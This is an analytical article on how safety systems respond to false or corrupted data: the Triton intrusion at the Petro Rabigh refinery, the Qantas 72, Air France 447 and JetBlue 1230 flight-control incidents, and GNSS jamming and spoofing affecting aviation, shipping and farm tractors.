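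That suggests a restart procedure that does not depend on the cause. The engineers would save the controller's memory and logs before anyone disconnects the power. They would then replace the suspect parts, load the approved program from a copy kept off the network, and check that the controller is running only that program. Gutmanis's team made a similar comparison in August and found discrepancies in the controllers' inputs and outputs. The reference copy should not be kept on the engineering computer, because an intruder who controls that computer might also alter the copy.

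The June repair may have done part of this by accident. If removing the processors cleared their memory, it probably also removed whatever had caused the mismatch. But the intruders could still reach the plant's computers, and Gutmanis said they ran programs there several times in June and July. The refinery operated this way for about eight weeks.

Locking the controllers might have been enough to prevent the August shutdown. Each has a physical key switch that blocks changes, and E&E News reports that the intruders could alter only the controllers that staff had left unlocked. According to Rhysider, operators had been getting daily alerts about the unlocked switches and clearing them. The controllers were about a ten-minute walk from the control room. In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, Schneider and the consultancy ARC Advisory Group list the unlocked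 switches among several lapses on site. The refinery could have turned the keys in June without suspecting anyone, since a controller in normal service doesn't need to accept changes.

When a company can't verify its safety system quickly, Jeffries and colleagues recommend other layers of protection, such as pressure relief valves, barriers to contain spills, and safety circuits built from simple relays, which are harder to attack through a network. They argue that with enough of these, a company can accept the risk of running while it restores the safety controllers. They also mention having people watch the process and shut it down by hand. This only works for dangers that develop slowly, because a person can't replace a controller that has 60 seconds to close a valve.

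### Who should decide

After the August shutdown, the managers discussed restarting before anyone had established the cause. Gutmanis told Rhysider that by the time he arrived, they had concluded that leaving the plant down was extremely expensive. The refinery restarted, and Gutmanis's team had to work beside it. "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems," he said later, in an interview quoted by WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities. The June mistake was understandable, but the August restart is harder to defend because by then six controllers had failed at once and staff had seen unauthorised changes and strange logins.

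Production managers are badly placed to decide alone whether to restart, since they answer for every day of lost output. The manufacturer is not much better placed, because although it can tell whether its controller works, it may never see the rest of the plant, and it has a commercial interest in how people explain the failure. In June, each party seems to have answered the question it was given, and no one was responsible for asking whether somebody had changed the program.

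A better arrangement would give the decision to restart to whoever is responsible for the plant's safety, and require a second signature from someone who has checked the computers and network. Either could keep the plant shut down. The main objection is delay, because a refinery may have no security specialist on site at a weekend. Jeffries and colleagues advise companies to plan in advance which outside investigators to call. Outside help would have come quickly at Petro Rabigh. Gutmanis's team took an overnight flight, and Schneider said its engineer responded within four hours of the August request.

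### The signs that people could have noticed

Idaho National Laboratory counted 46 observable signs of the intrusion, 41 of them before the August shutdown. It rated 14 of those as highly perceivable. The laboratory concludes that staff could have understood and responded to the attack in less than ten days if they had identified the signs earlier. It dates the first specific signs to about 23 May, so ten days counted from then would end around the time of the June shutdown.

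The count is less impressive than it looks. It includes some signs twice because the laboratory lists signs separately under each of the intruders' techniques, and two of the 46 are lost production and lost revenue. The laboratory also compiled its list from published analyses, after investigators had worked out what to look for. Several entries are kinds of network traffic that a busy plant may produce every day.

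The laboratory doesn't report how often the same signs appear when there is no attack. If, for example, each of the 14 appeared innocently in one out of every five quarters, a plant would see about three in an ordinary quarter. Investigating every one would mean opening about eleven inquiries a year without finding an attack. Seeing most of the 14 together would be far more suspicious, but the safety engineers, the control-room staff and the IT department each saw different ones, and someone would have had to combine their observations.

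The list also leaves out the most conspicuous sign, the June shutdown itself. It is unfair to expect staff to have recognised malware that nobody had seen before, but they could have asked why a controller with no apparent fault had stopped a refinery.

### Could an intruder use the shutdown as a weapon?

A serious objection to always halting the plant when a safety controller's processors disagree is that anyone who can make them disagree can halt the plant. Investigators from FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh hired, considered three possible aims for the attack, one of which was simply to stop production. The intruders did stop it twice, for more than two weeks in total, apparently without meaning to.

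In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the intruders wanted to disable the safety systems while the refinery appeared to operate normally. If so, a controller that ignored the mismatch in its own failed check and carried on instead of shutting down would have helped them.

*Incident results in evaluation of functional safety life cycle*, published in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, describes a 2018 accident in which a shutdown failed. An oil station tripped after a dip in its power supply, but its emergency valves did not close, so crude oil kept arriving. The oil overfilled a drum in the flare system, and burning liquid came out of the flare stack as fireballs until operators shut off the incoming flow by hand. No one was hurt. There was no attacker, and the operators could see that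 something was wrong.

The two risks can be compared roughly. Let $S$ be the cost of a stoppage, $L$ the loss from an accident with no working protection, and $p$ the chance of such an accident before engineers repair the controller. Carrying on is cheaper only if

$$pL < S.$$

Suppose a stoppage costs 10 million dollars and a major explosion costs 2 billion, leaving aside any deaths. Carrying on is then cheaper only if $p$ is below 1 in 200. If the plant needs its safety system once in ten years and the repair takes a week, an accidental mismatch will coincide with a real emergency about once in 520 times, so carrying on looks cheaper on these figures.

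The possibility of an attack changes the answer, because an intruder can both disable the protection and cause the emergency. If one mismatch in a hundred is caused by an intruder, and that intruder has a 50% chance of causing an accident, $p$ rises to about 1 in 145, and stopping is cheaper. All these numbers are invented, but they show how a small chance of sabotage can outweigh the risk from accidental causes.

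The objection is stronger if the intruder can trigger the shutdown repeatedly. Each restart is hazardous, and after the fourth or fifth stoppage the managers will be tempted to bypass the safety system, which would help the intruder more than the shutdowns did. Gould discusses delaying some trips to avoid needless shutdowns. This can work when a temperature is drifting and engineers have calculated how long the drift can safely continue. They can't make that calculation for a controller whose program is in doubt, because nobody knows when the plant will next need the controller.

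Refineries can instead speed up recovery and make the shutdown harder to trigger by locking the controllers and separating them from other networks. The intruders seem to have understood the value of a fast recovery. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, prosecutors allege that one of them returned several weeks after the August shutdown and broke into a file server, looking for records of how the refinery had responded. A company that expects to need its restart plan during an attack should therefore keep it where an intruder on its network can't read or change it.

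## Aircraft that received false data in flight: 2008, 2009 and 2025

An airliner in cruise cannot shut down as the refinery did, so its computers or pilots must keep flying it even when the instruments send false data. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, the flight computers acted on false data and twice pushed the nose down. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the computers rejected the airspeed readings and left the flying to the crew, who lost control. On JetBlue flight 1230 in 2025, a flight computer pushed the nose down although investigators found nothing wrong with the sensors.

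### Qantas 72: two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

The Qantas aircraft, an Airbus A330, left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. On an A330, the pilots' sticks send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Three air data inertial reference units each supply the computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and the aircraft's attitude.

At 12:40 local time, at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, in all its data. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, while the pilots were still working out what had failed, the computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second dive, of about 400 feet, followed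 at 12:45. The crew landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, about an hour later.

At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The computers already had a filter for bad angle-of-attack readings:

1. While the three units agree, the computers use the average of angles 1 and 2.
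2. If angle 1 or angle 2 differs markedly from the other two values, the computers use a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, they go back to the current readings.

This works well for a single spike. Suppose that the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 sends 50 degrees for a fifth of a second (these figures are invented). The computers switch to the stored 2 degrees, and the spike is long gone when the hold ends. But if unit 1 sends another spike just as the hold ends, the computers average the current readings and get

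$$\frac{50 + 2}{2} = 26 \text{ degrees}.$$

At cruising speed, that would mean a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift, so the computers push the nose down. If the disagreement had lasted more than a second, it would have done less harm, because the computers would have excluded unit 1 for the rest of the flight.

Over Bilbao, the computers rejected the one working sensor because the two frozen ones agreed. On the Qantas flight, units 2 and 3 worked normally, so the majority was right throughout. If the computers had always taken the middle of the three values, they would have got 2 degrees during every spike in this example. Averaging probably has advantages too, because air that meets the nose from one side affects the left and right sensors differently, and an average partly cancels the error.

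Airbus missed the gap in the filter in its reviews, safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992. The gap had caused only one dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The spikes were also rare. The ATSB knew of three cases in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, or about one in 43 million hours. At that rate, an aircraft with three such units that flew 4,000 hours a year would experience the spikes about once in 3,600 years.

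Two of the three cases involved the same unit on the same aircraft, in 2006 and 2008, so the risk was not spread evenly across units. The ATSB thought a small number of units probably had hardware that was slightly susceptible to some rare trigger.

### The search for a trigger

ATSB's preliminary report, published 38 days after the flight, linked the dives to two spikes in the angle-of-attack data. The final report, published more than three years after the flight, did not identify what triggered the spikes. It described a probable mechanism in which the unit's processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. For example, the unit could have sent out an altitude value labelled as an angle of attack.

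ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, lists the tests, none of which found a relevant fault. Engineers took the unit apart and checked each of its nine circuit boards. They ran it through rapid changes of temperature and vibration, and examined components under high magnification. They also exposed a similar unit to radio interference at about 2.5 times the power in its design specification. The manufacturer searched the software for a shared memory location that might explain why so many quantities had spiked.

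All three known cases had occurred off Western Australia, although far apart, and a naval radio station stands near Learmonth. On 17 May 2009 investigators therefore flew the same aircraft, with different data units, from Sydney to Learmonth and spent about two hours near the station while it was operating. Instruments beside unit 1 recorded nothing unusual. The flight lasted less than 11 hours, so it was very unlikely to reproduce a failure that occurs once in 43 million hours. The investigators were instead measuring the interference that reached the unit, and they could not measure how the original unit would have responded in 2008.

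Another possible cause was a particle from space. High-energy particles constantly hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. A neutron that strikes a chip can change a stored 1 to a 0 or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip or a single event upset. This usually does no permanent damage, and switching the equipment off and on clears it. The Qantas unit worked normally after it was switched off and on, but a software fault can also disappear that way.

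In its final report, ATSB judged a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat or vibration, and radio interference each to be unlikely. It found too little evidence to decide whether a particle had flipped a bit. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, reports that ATSB called a bit flip "extremely unlikely", but this does not match ATSB's summary. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist who advised the investigation, complained in Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray* that the question "was left open, surprisingly."

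The ATSB's caution seems right. A bit flip leaves no physical trace, so it is hard to confirm or rule out. Investigators who accept it whenever every other explanation looks unlikely will sometimes blame a particle when the real cause is a fault nobody thought to test for.

### Repairing the filter anyway

The dives happened because unit 1 sent the spikes and the filter let some of them through. Airbus could prevent another dive by dealing with either cause. It first gave crews a procedure for handling a unit that failed in this way, and later changed how the computers process the angle of attack. The new design works whether the next spikes come from a particle, a loose connection, a radio transmitter or an attacker. The engineers needed only the pattern of the false data to design it, and the flight recorder had preserved that pattern.

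Northrop Grumman, which made the data units, did not know the exact failure mechanism, so its engineers had little scope to redesign the hardware. The unit's built-in tests covered almost every problem the designers had expected but not this one, so the company improved the tests.

This kind of repair covers only the pattern that engineers have already seen. It would not have helped over Bilbao six years later, because the frozen sensors sent no spikes.

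The computers might have avoided the Qantas dives, even with the gap in the filter, if their default had been to stop using a whole unit as soon as it reported a fault in one half. Unit 1 had flagged its inertial data (attitude, for example) as invalid but kept sending its air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. The computers had two minutes to stop using it, and two good units left. On other flights, where only the inertial half had failed, this default would discard good air data. If the two remaining units later disagreed, the computers would have no third reading to show which was wrong.

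### Air France 447: the computers hand over

On 1 June 2009 another A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed, while it cruised at about 35,000 feet.

Because both aircraft were the same type, the ATSB checked for a link between the Air France and Qantas flights and found important differences. The Air France aircraft's data units and probes came from different manufacturers than those on the Qantas aircraft. The Air France aircraft had also transmitted maintenance messages showing inconsistent airspeeds, while the Qantas aircraft had recorded no such messages.

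The Air France computers handled the false data better than the Qantas computers had. They detected that the speed readings disagreed and stopped using them. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The aircraft was in level flight, its engines and control surfaces worked, and the speed readings would return within about a minute.

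The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the rest of the flight in its final report of July 2012. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection, too late to work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned.

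According to the BEA, the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. The computers had detected that the readings were inconsistent, but nothing in the cockpit showed this clearly. The pilots saw the effects, such as the autopilot disconnecting and the controls changing mode, and had to infer the cause while flying by hand. They had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

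The stall warning later misled them as well. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which was necessary to recover from the stall, raised the measured speed and brought the warning back.

Airbus already had a procedure for unreliable airspeed that did not depend on the cause. Pilots set a known nose angle and engine power, which together keep the aircraft at a reasonable speed whether the problem is ice, insects or a broken sensor. The crew did not follow the procedure. In principle, the computers could have held the nose angle themselves, because the inertial data were still good, and alerted the pilots that the airspeed was unreliable. That would have been enough for the critical minute. It would have been riskier if the probes had stayed blocked,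 or if the aircraft had already been close to a stall, because nobody would have known how fast it was going.

Nor does a handover usually end like this. In earlier cases of iced probes that the BEA reviewed, crews had kept control. But a default that relies on people has to work for a surprised crew at night, and on this flight it gave them a diagnosis to make in under a minute. (Remote helpers for driverless cars also take over without having watched the problem develop, though usually the car is already standing still.)

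On 31 August 2009, before it had the full explanation, EASA took the precaution of ordering airlines to replace the make of probe fitted to the Air France aircraft. Search teams did not recover the flight recorders until May 2011.

### JetBlue 1230: a dive with no faulty sensor

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and levelled the aircraft after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced on the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025). In New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), a passenger recalls that a food cart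 pinned one flight attendant against the ceiling. The crew diverted to Tampa.

Investigators first suspected turbulence, but there were no storms nearby. The flight recorder showed that the elevator, the part of the tail that pitches the nose up and down, had moved in step with the forces on the passengers, so a command had caused the dive. The autopilot was on throughout, which ruled out a pilot pushing the stick. That did not rule out earlier tampering with the software, so the computers also needed examining.

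The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. One moves the control surfaces while the other monitors it and can take over. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that JetBlue's technicians used the flight data to trace the dive to ELAC 2, replaced the unit and found no further faults. Engineers examined both ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, in France, with NTSB investigators present. New York magazine reports that they found no damage or software error. The sensors showed no defect either.

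### Solar radiation, cosmic rays or a switchover

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, it specifically named solar flares.

A bit flip changes a single binary digit, but it can change a number greatly. In binary, 46 is 101110. Changing the second digit to a 1 gives 111110, which is 62, and a flip in a longer number can turn 0 into 256. If the number represents how steeply the aircraft is climbing, the computer will respond to a climb that isn't happening.

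The Sun is a less convincing explanation. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, a statement from the University of Surrey, found Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling" because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. A large solar event briefly raised levels at cruising altitude to almost ten times normal on 11 November, but that was 12 days after the dive. Cosmic rays, which are particles from outside the solar system, arrive all the time, and STCE considers one of them the most plausible cause.

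Airlines could ground vulnerable aircraft for a day when forecasters warn of a solar storm, as they can for some storms, but nobody can forecast a single cosmic ray, so the aircraft has to tolerate it. The low solar activity on 30 October therefore strengthens the case for a repair.

It is less clear that a particle was involved. According to STCE, Airbus tried many scenarios on a simulator that includes real aircraft components and ruled out all except a bit flip. This inference depends on Airbus having listed every plausible alternative, and ATSB declined to make it after the Qantas flight.

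Some of the passengers have a different explanation and have sued JetBlue and Airbus. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring problem with handovers from one ELAC to the other, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Their lawyers point out that French experts mentioned a switchover and not radiation. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* does say that the dive "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", but BEA attributes this to preliminary data from the American authorities, so it is not a separate French finding. A switchover may also have ended the dive rather than caused it. New York magazine reports that the second ELAC detected the problem and took over. The order of events on the flight recorder should settle this, but the NTSB has not published it.

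The NTSB has not endorsed the radiation theory. Its preliminary report, released on 29 January 2026, mentions only that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The final report was still pending in early August 2026, nine months after the flight.

### Why the software matters more than the particle

Bit flips are probably too common to explain by themselves why one A320 dived. STCE cites an estimate of about 60 errors an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of the November storm. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the ordinary rate at cruising altitude is roughly six. If each of 6,000 aircraft has one vulnerable megabyte in its flight computer and flies ten hours a day, the fleet would have about 360 flips a day. The megabyte is a guess, and memory chips vary a great deal, but even if 360 is a hundred times too high,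 there would be several flips a day, nearly all of which must be harmless.

Designers have several ways to make bit flips harmless. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes his work on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. The system had redundant computers, and the software also kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with each 1 stored as a 0 and each 0 as a 1. If a particle changed one copy, the software restored it from the others. The reversed copy is useful because a fault that set all three copies to zero would make them disagree rather than falsely agree.

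The affected A320s were running a recent ELAC software version called L104. Daniels suspects that it added a function that the other computer channels did not check, and that it lacked protection such as triple copies, though he says this is a guess. Matthew Owens, a space physicist quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), reasons similarly that software can hardly change how particles interact with a chip, so an older version presumably helps by keeping the resulting glitch from becoming serious.

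If they are right, the particle in 2025, like the unknown trigger in 2008, produced a wrong number, and the software failed to stop it from reaching the tail.

### Grounding 6,000 aircraft on a probable cause

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency directives on the same day as Airbus's announcement. Airlines had to install the previous version, L103+, on every affected aircraft before its next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

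About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) later reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting on 1 December. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The agency estimated three hours of labour for each, or $255, not counting parts. Cancelled flights surely cost much more.

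Regulators grounded so many aircraft after one lost 100 feet over the Gulf because they were worried about a larger movement of the elevator. In the worst case, that movement could exceed what the structure can bear and break up the aircraft in flight. Grounding the aircraft to prevent this was a small disruption by comparison, since the remedy took a few hours.

Going back to L103+ can help wherever the particle came from, and even if there was no particle, but only if the fault lies in L104. If the passengers' lawyers are right about the switchover, the older software will help only if it handles switchovers differently. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, does not rule out their explanation. It still describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It also allows newer versions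 that Airbus approves, so airlines need not stay on L103+ indefinitely.

Airbus knew more when it made the repair after the Qantas flight than it did in 2025, because it knew exactly which readings had passed the filter and could test a new filter against them. In 2025 it withdrew a whole software version, L104, along with any improvements that version had brought. Withdrawing a version is cruder but much faster, and engineers can do it before they have located the flaw.

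### When carrying on is the only choice

Fail-operational flight controls can still do harm. On the Qantas and JetBlue flights, the computers kept moving the elevators promptly and accurately, but in response to events that were not happening. An aircraft therefore has to be able to drop a source of data without losing its controls, and to check each value when it is used. The Qantas computers did compare values, but for an instant, as they stopped holding an earlier value, they used an average that included a false one. False satellite positions pose a similar problem because a receiver can pass them on as valid.

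No check will catch every error, so it also helps to limit the effect of a single wrong calculation. At 35,000 feet, an A320 could move its elevator gently at first if only one computer calculated that a dive was necessary, and move it fully once a second computer reached the same result. This would not have helped the Qantas aircraft, whose computers all received the same false spikes. It would also be dangerous near the ground, where a real stall leaves no time to wait for a second computer. The limit would have to vary with altitude, and every such rule adds a condition that the software's designers can get wrong.

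When the computers cannot continue, they should report what they have detected. The Air France computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. A plain message reporting this, with the nose held steady until a pilot took over, would have made the crew's task much easier. The crew may already be hearing several alarms, so the message has to stand out from warnings about the failure's consequences.

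Seat belts protect passengers in all of these failures, and in turbulence. The ATSB had information on 147 passengers who were seated when the Qantas aircraft first dived, and 60 of them were not wearing belts. Those who wore belts had fewer and less severe injuries. A loose belt is not enough, though. Two JetBlue passengers who wore theirs loosely hit their heads on the panel above.

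## Satellite navigation that fails or lies: aircraft, ships, drones and tractors

Airliners, ships, drones and many tractors calculate their positions using signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS. These signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a stronger transmitter can easily drown them out. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, armed forces have done this so often, mostly to stop drones and missiles, that airline crews on some routes expect it. Airliners usually continue safely because they have other ways to find their position, but small drones and tractors often have no alternative that is accurate enough.

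### Losing a position and getting a false one

A receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance. It needs three satellites to calculate its position and a fourth to calculate the error in its own clock. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check whether all the distances are consistent. Like a vote among three sensors, this check catches one bad signal but not several bad signals that agree with each other.

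A receiver loses its position when it can't pick out enough satellite signals. Someone may be jamming the signals by drowning them out with another transmission, but a broken antenna cable or a solar storm can have the same effect. Jamming can also be accidental. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists a malfunctioning television station as a possible source. These causes look alike from inside the vehicle because the receiver detects only that usable signals are missing.

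A receiver can also report a false position because someone is broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing), because the receiver is defective, or because real signals have reflected off buildings. Crews generally notice jamming at once, but a false position may go unnoticed until it conflicts with another instrument. According to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and their side effects can look alike. The agency therefore discusses both as "suspected causes, regardless of their actual cause".

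### How common interference is in 2025 and 2026

IATA uses data recorded on board aircraft rather than pilots' reports. The rate of GPS losses doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely rose, to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Since 2023, reported spoofing has risen 193% and reported jamming 67%, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

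The problem is worst near wars and tense borders. Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, more than 27% of the region's flights experienced interference. In the week to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 affected flight information regions (the blocks into which authorities divide airspace), stretching from Warsaw to Bangkok.

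Worldwide totals are much less certain. A researcher quoted in Hunt's 2026 CNN article, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, estimated that interference affects about 900 flights a day, but the Baltic count alone is more than 1,000 a day. If IATA's rate held for all of the world's roughly 100,000 daily airline flights, there would be several thousand signal losses a day, though one flight can have several. The sources evidently count different things, and a brief loss may not disrupt a flight.

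IATA's figure also counts signal losses from any cause. A broken receiver affects only one aircraft, so EASA tries to exclude such faults by looking for several aircraft in one area whose position quality was good earlier in the flight and then dropped. But a solar storm can affect many aircraft, so EASA describes its results as possible interference.

Ships have the same problem. In March 2025 the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications called on governments to protect satellite navigation and keep older navigation aids working. During the fighting between Israel and Iran that June, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. Two tankers, the *Adalynn* and the *Front Eagle*, collided there on 17 June. The interference may not have caused the collision, which the United Arab Emirates attributed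 to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. An officer who doubts the ship's position can slow down while taking radar bearings from the coast, whereas an airline pilot can slow down only within narrow limits.

### "Pull up" at cruising height

Airliners have two kinds of warning against flying into the ground. The basic kind uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The newer kind checks the terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's satellite position and altitude with a stored map. If the position or altitude is false, the system may calculate that the aircraft is about to hit a mountain and sound a spoken "pull up" warning at 35,000 feet.

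Thai Airways analysed 2,793 flights from 2024 and 2025. It found spoofing on 499 of them and recorded 255 "terrain pull up" events, about one for every two spoofed flights, although some flights may have had several.

AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) describes a nearly 2,000-response survey by OpsGroup, an association of pilots, dispatchers and controllers. About 70% of the crew members who responded rated their concern about GPS spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. Worried pilots were probably more likely to answer, so the share among all pilots may be lower. OpsGroup's working group was most concerned about the terrain warning, because it often stays unreliable even after GPS returns.

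Pilots who get used to discounting false alarms may also dismiss a real one, Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association warns in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025). A pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch off the terrain function to silence it. The FAA's guide on interference, which Hunt quotes, says that once crews lose trust in such systems, "it can be difficult to regain."

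FAA slides from 2024 reduce the pilot's choice to ignoring the terrain alarm or carrying out the mandatory escape manoeuvre. Ignoring a real alarm may kill everyone on board, while obeying a false one means climbing steeply, without clearance, through heights where other aircraft may be flying. EASA reports that some crews have made such climbs after false alarms. The terrain alarm also takes priority over the traffic alarm, so a crew may get less warning of an aircraft above.

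The two risks can be compared if both mistakes would be equally deadly. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are real, and $c$ the chance that an unnecessary climb ends in a collision. Obeying is safer if

$$p > (1-p)\,c.$$

A long run of false alarms is a poor reason to ignore the next one. Suppose one alarm in 10,000 is real and one unnecessary climb in a million causes a collision (both figures are invented). Always obeying the alarm is then about 100 times safer than always ignoring it, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 climbs are unnecessary.

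Pilots can do much better than either rule by checking their height. The highest mountain on Earth is about 29,000 feet, so if the pressure altimeter, which doesn't use satellites, reads 35,000 feet, the terrain alarm is false whether the cause is spoofing, a broken receiver or a corrupted map. When the crew is descending to an airport through cloud, they can't rule out a mountain so easily.

The crew guidance in OpsGroup's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) follows this distinction. It suggests switching off the look-ahead function in cruise, if the airline's procedures allow it, and obeying basic radio-altimeter warnings immediately at any time. The crew must then remember to switch the function back on. OpsGroup recommends tying the reminder to a place on the route rather than a time, since spoofing can also change the aircraft's clock. The basic warnings alone protect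 less well because the radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, so they give little notice of a steep ridge ahead.

In July 2026 EASA recommended a new radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", for a crew that climbs after such an alarm, so that the controller can warn other aircraft. This lowers $c$ in the formula above, so obeying the alarm becomes safer even if the number of false alarms stays the same. It would be better if the warning computer rejected sudden jumps in position and compared satellite altitude with pressure altitude before sounding the alarm. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that better filters for such jumps would help, and that it was "disappointing" that manufacturers had not already fixed some of these problems.

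### What pilots suspect first

An experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University suggests that crews can't count on recognising spoofing quickly. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how 30 student pilots flew a simulated Cessna while researchers falsified data such as distance, course and speed. The students took about 47 seconds on average to respond, with the most experienced group averaging 42 seconds and the beginners 52. At first, all 30 appeared to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed.

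That guess was reasonable. Two of the three scenarios falsified the displayed airspeed, which a real Cessna measures from air pressure, so an instrument failure would have been a good explanation. The simulator also gave no alarms, and the map display stayed correct because the researchers had no way to falsify it. When unsure, the experienced students were more likely to call someone on the radio, which was more useful than their diagnoses because it helps with either a failed instrument or an attack.

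### New Mexico, 2026: a known cause and a mountain

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, even though air traffic controllers had identified the cause of its navigation trouble almost immediately. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the Beech C90 left Roswell at about 23:52 the night before to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's pre-flight briefing included a notice about the jamming. The notice gave only coded coordinates and a radius, and it is unclear whether the crew knew about the jamming, according to *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

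Just after midnight a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet too high. They replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller gave them one and, less than a minute later, asked a supervisor to have the military stop jamming. Normal tracking data returned at 00:07. The pilots then reported that they could see Ruidoso and continue by eye, and the controller cleared them to do so. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military it could resume. Five minutes later the aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains, which lay between it and the airport, at about 9,950 feet. All four people on board died.

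The medical plane's crew had reported seeing Ruidoso, and there was no moon. On such a night, a lit town is visible from far away, but an unlit ridge may not be. This could answer a safety consultant quoted in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, who asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. The crew's eyesight was independent of GPS, but it was a poor way to detect the mountain in the dark.

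The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash, and its preliminary report does not mention whether a terrain warning sounded. The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) suggests only that jamming may have contributed. The controller was planning to line the aircraft up with the ground-based landing system, and following those headings would probably have been safer. However, AOPA notes that the airport's automated weather broadcast was out of service, which ruled out an authorised instrument approach. The crew could still have stayed at about 12,600 feet, well above the highest peak, until they passed the mountains. The supervisor could have waited until the aircraft landed before letting the jamming resume.

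### Tractors in the solar storm of May 2024

A natural event can also make satellite navigation fail over a huge area. On 10 May 2024 a geomagnetic storm reached the top of NOAA's five-step scale for the first time since October 2003. Such storms disturb the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, and so change how long satellite signals take to pass through it. (Radiation from the Sun can also upset computers directly, as Airbus suspected after the JetBlue dive.)

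Farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. Many of their tractors steer themselves to within a few centimetres with the help of a base station, a fixed receiver whose exact position is known. The base station compares that position with the one it calculates from satellite signals and sends the difference to the tractor as a correction. This works if the signals reaching both receivers are delayed by the same amount. During the storm the delays varied too much from place to place, so some tractors lost guidance and others received wrong corrections.

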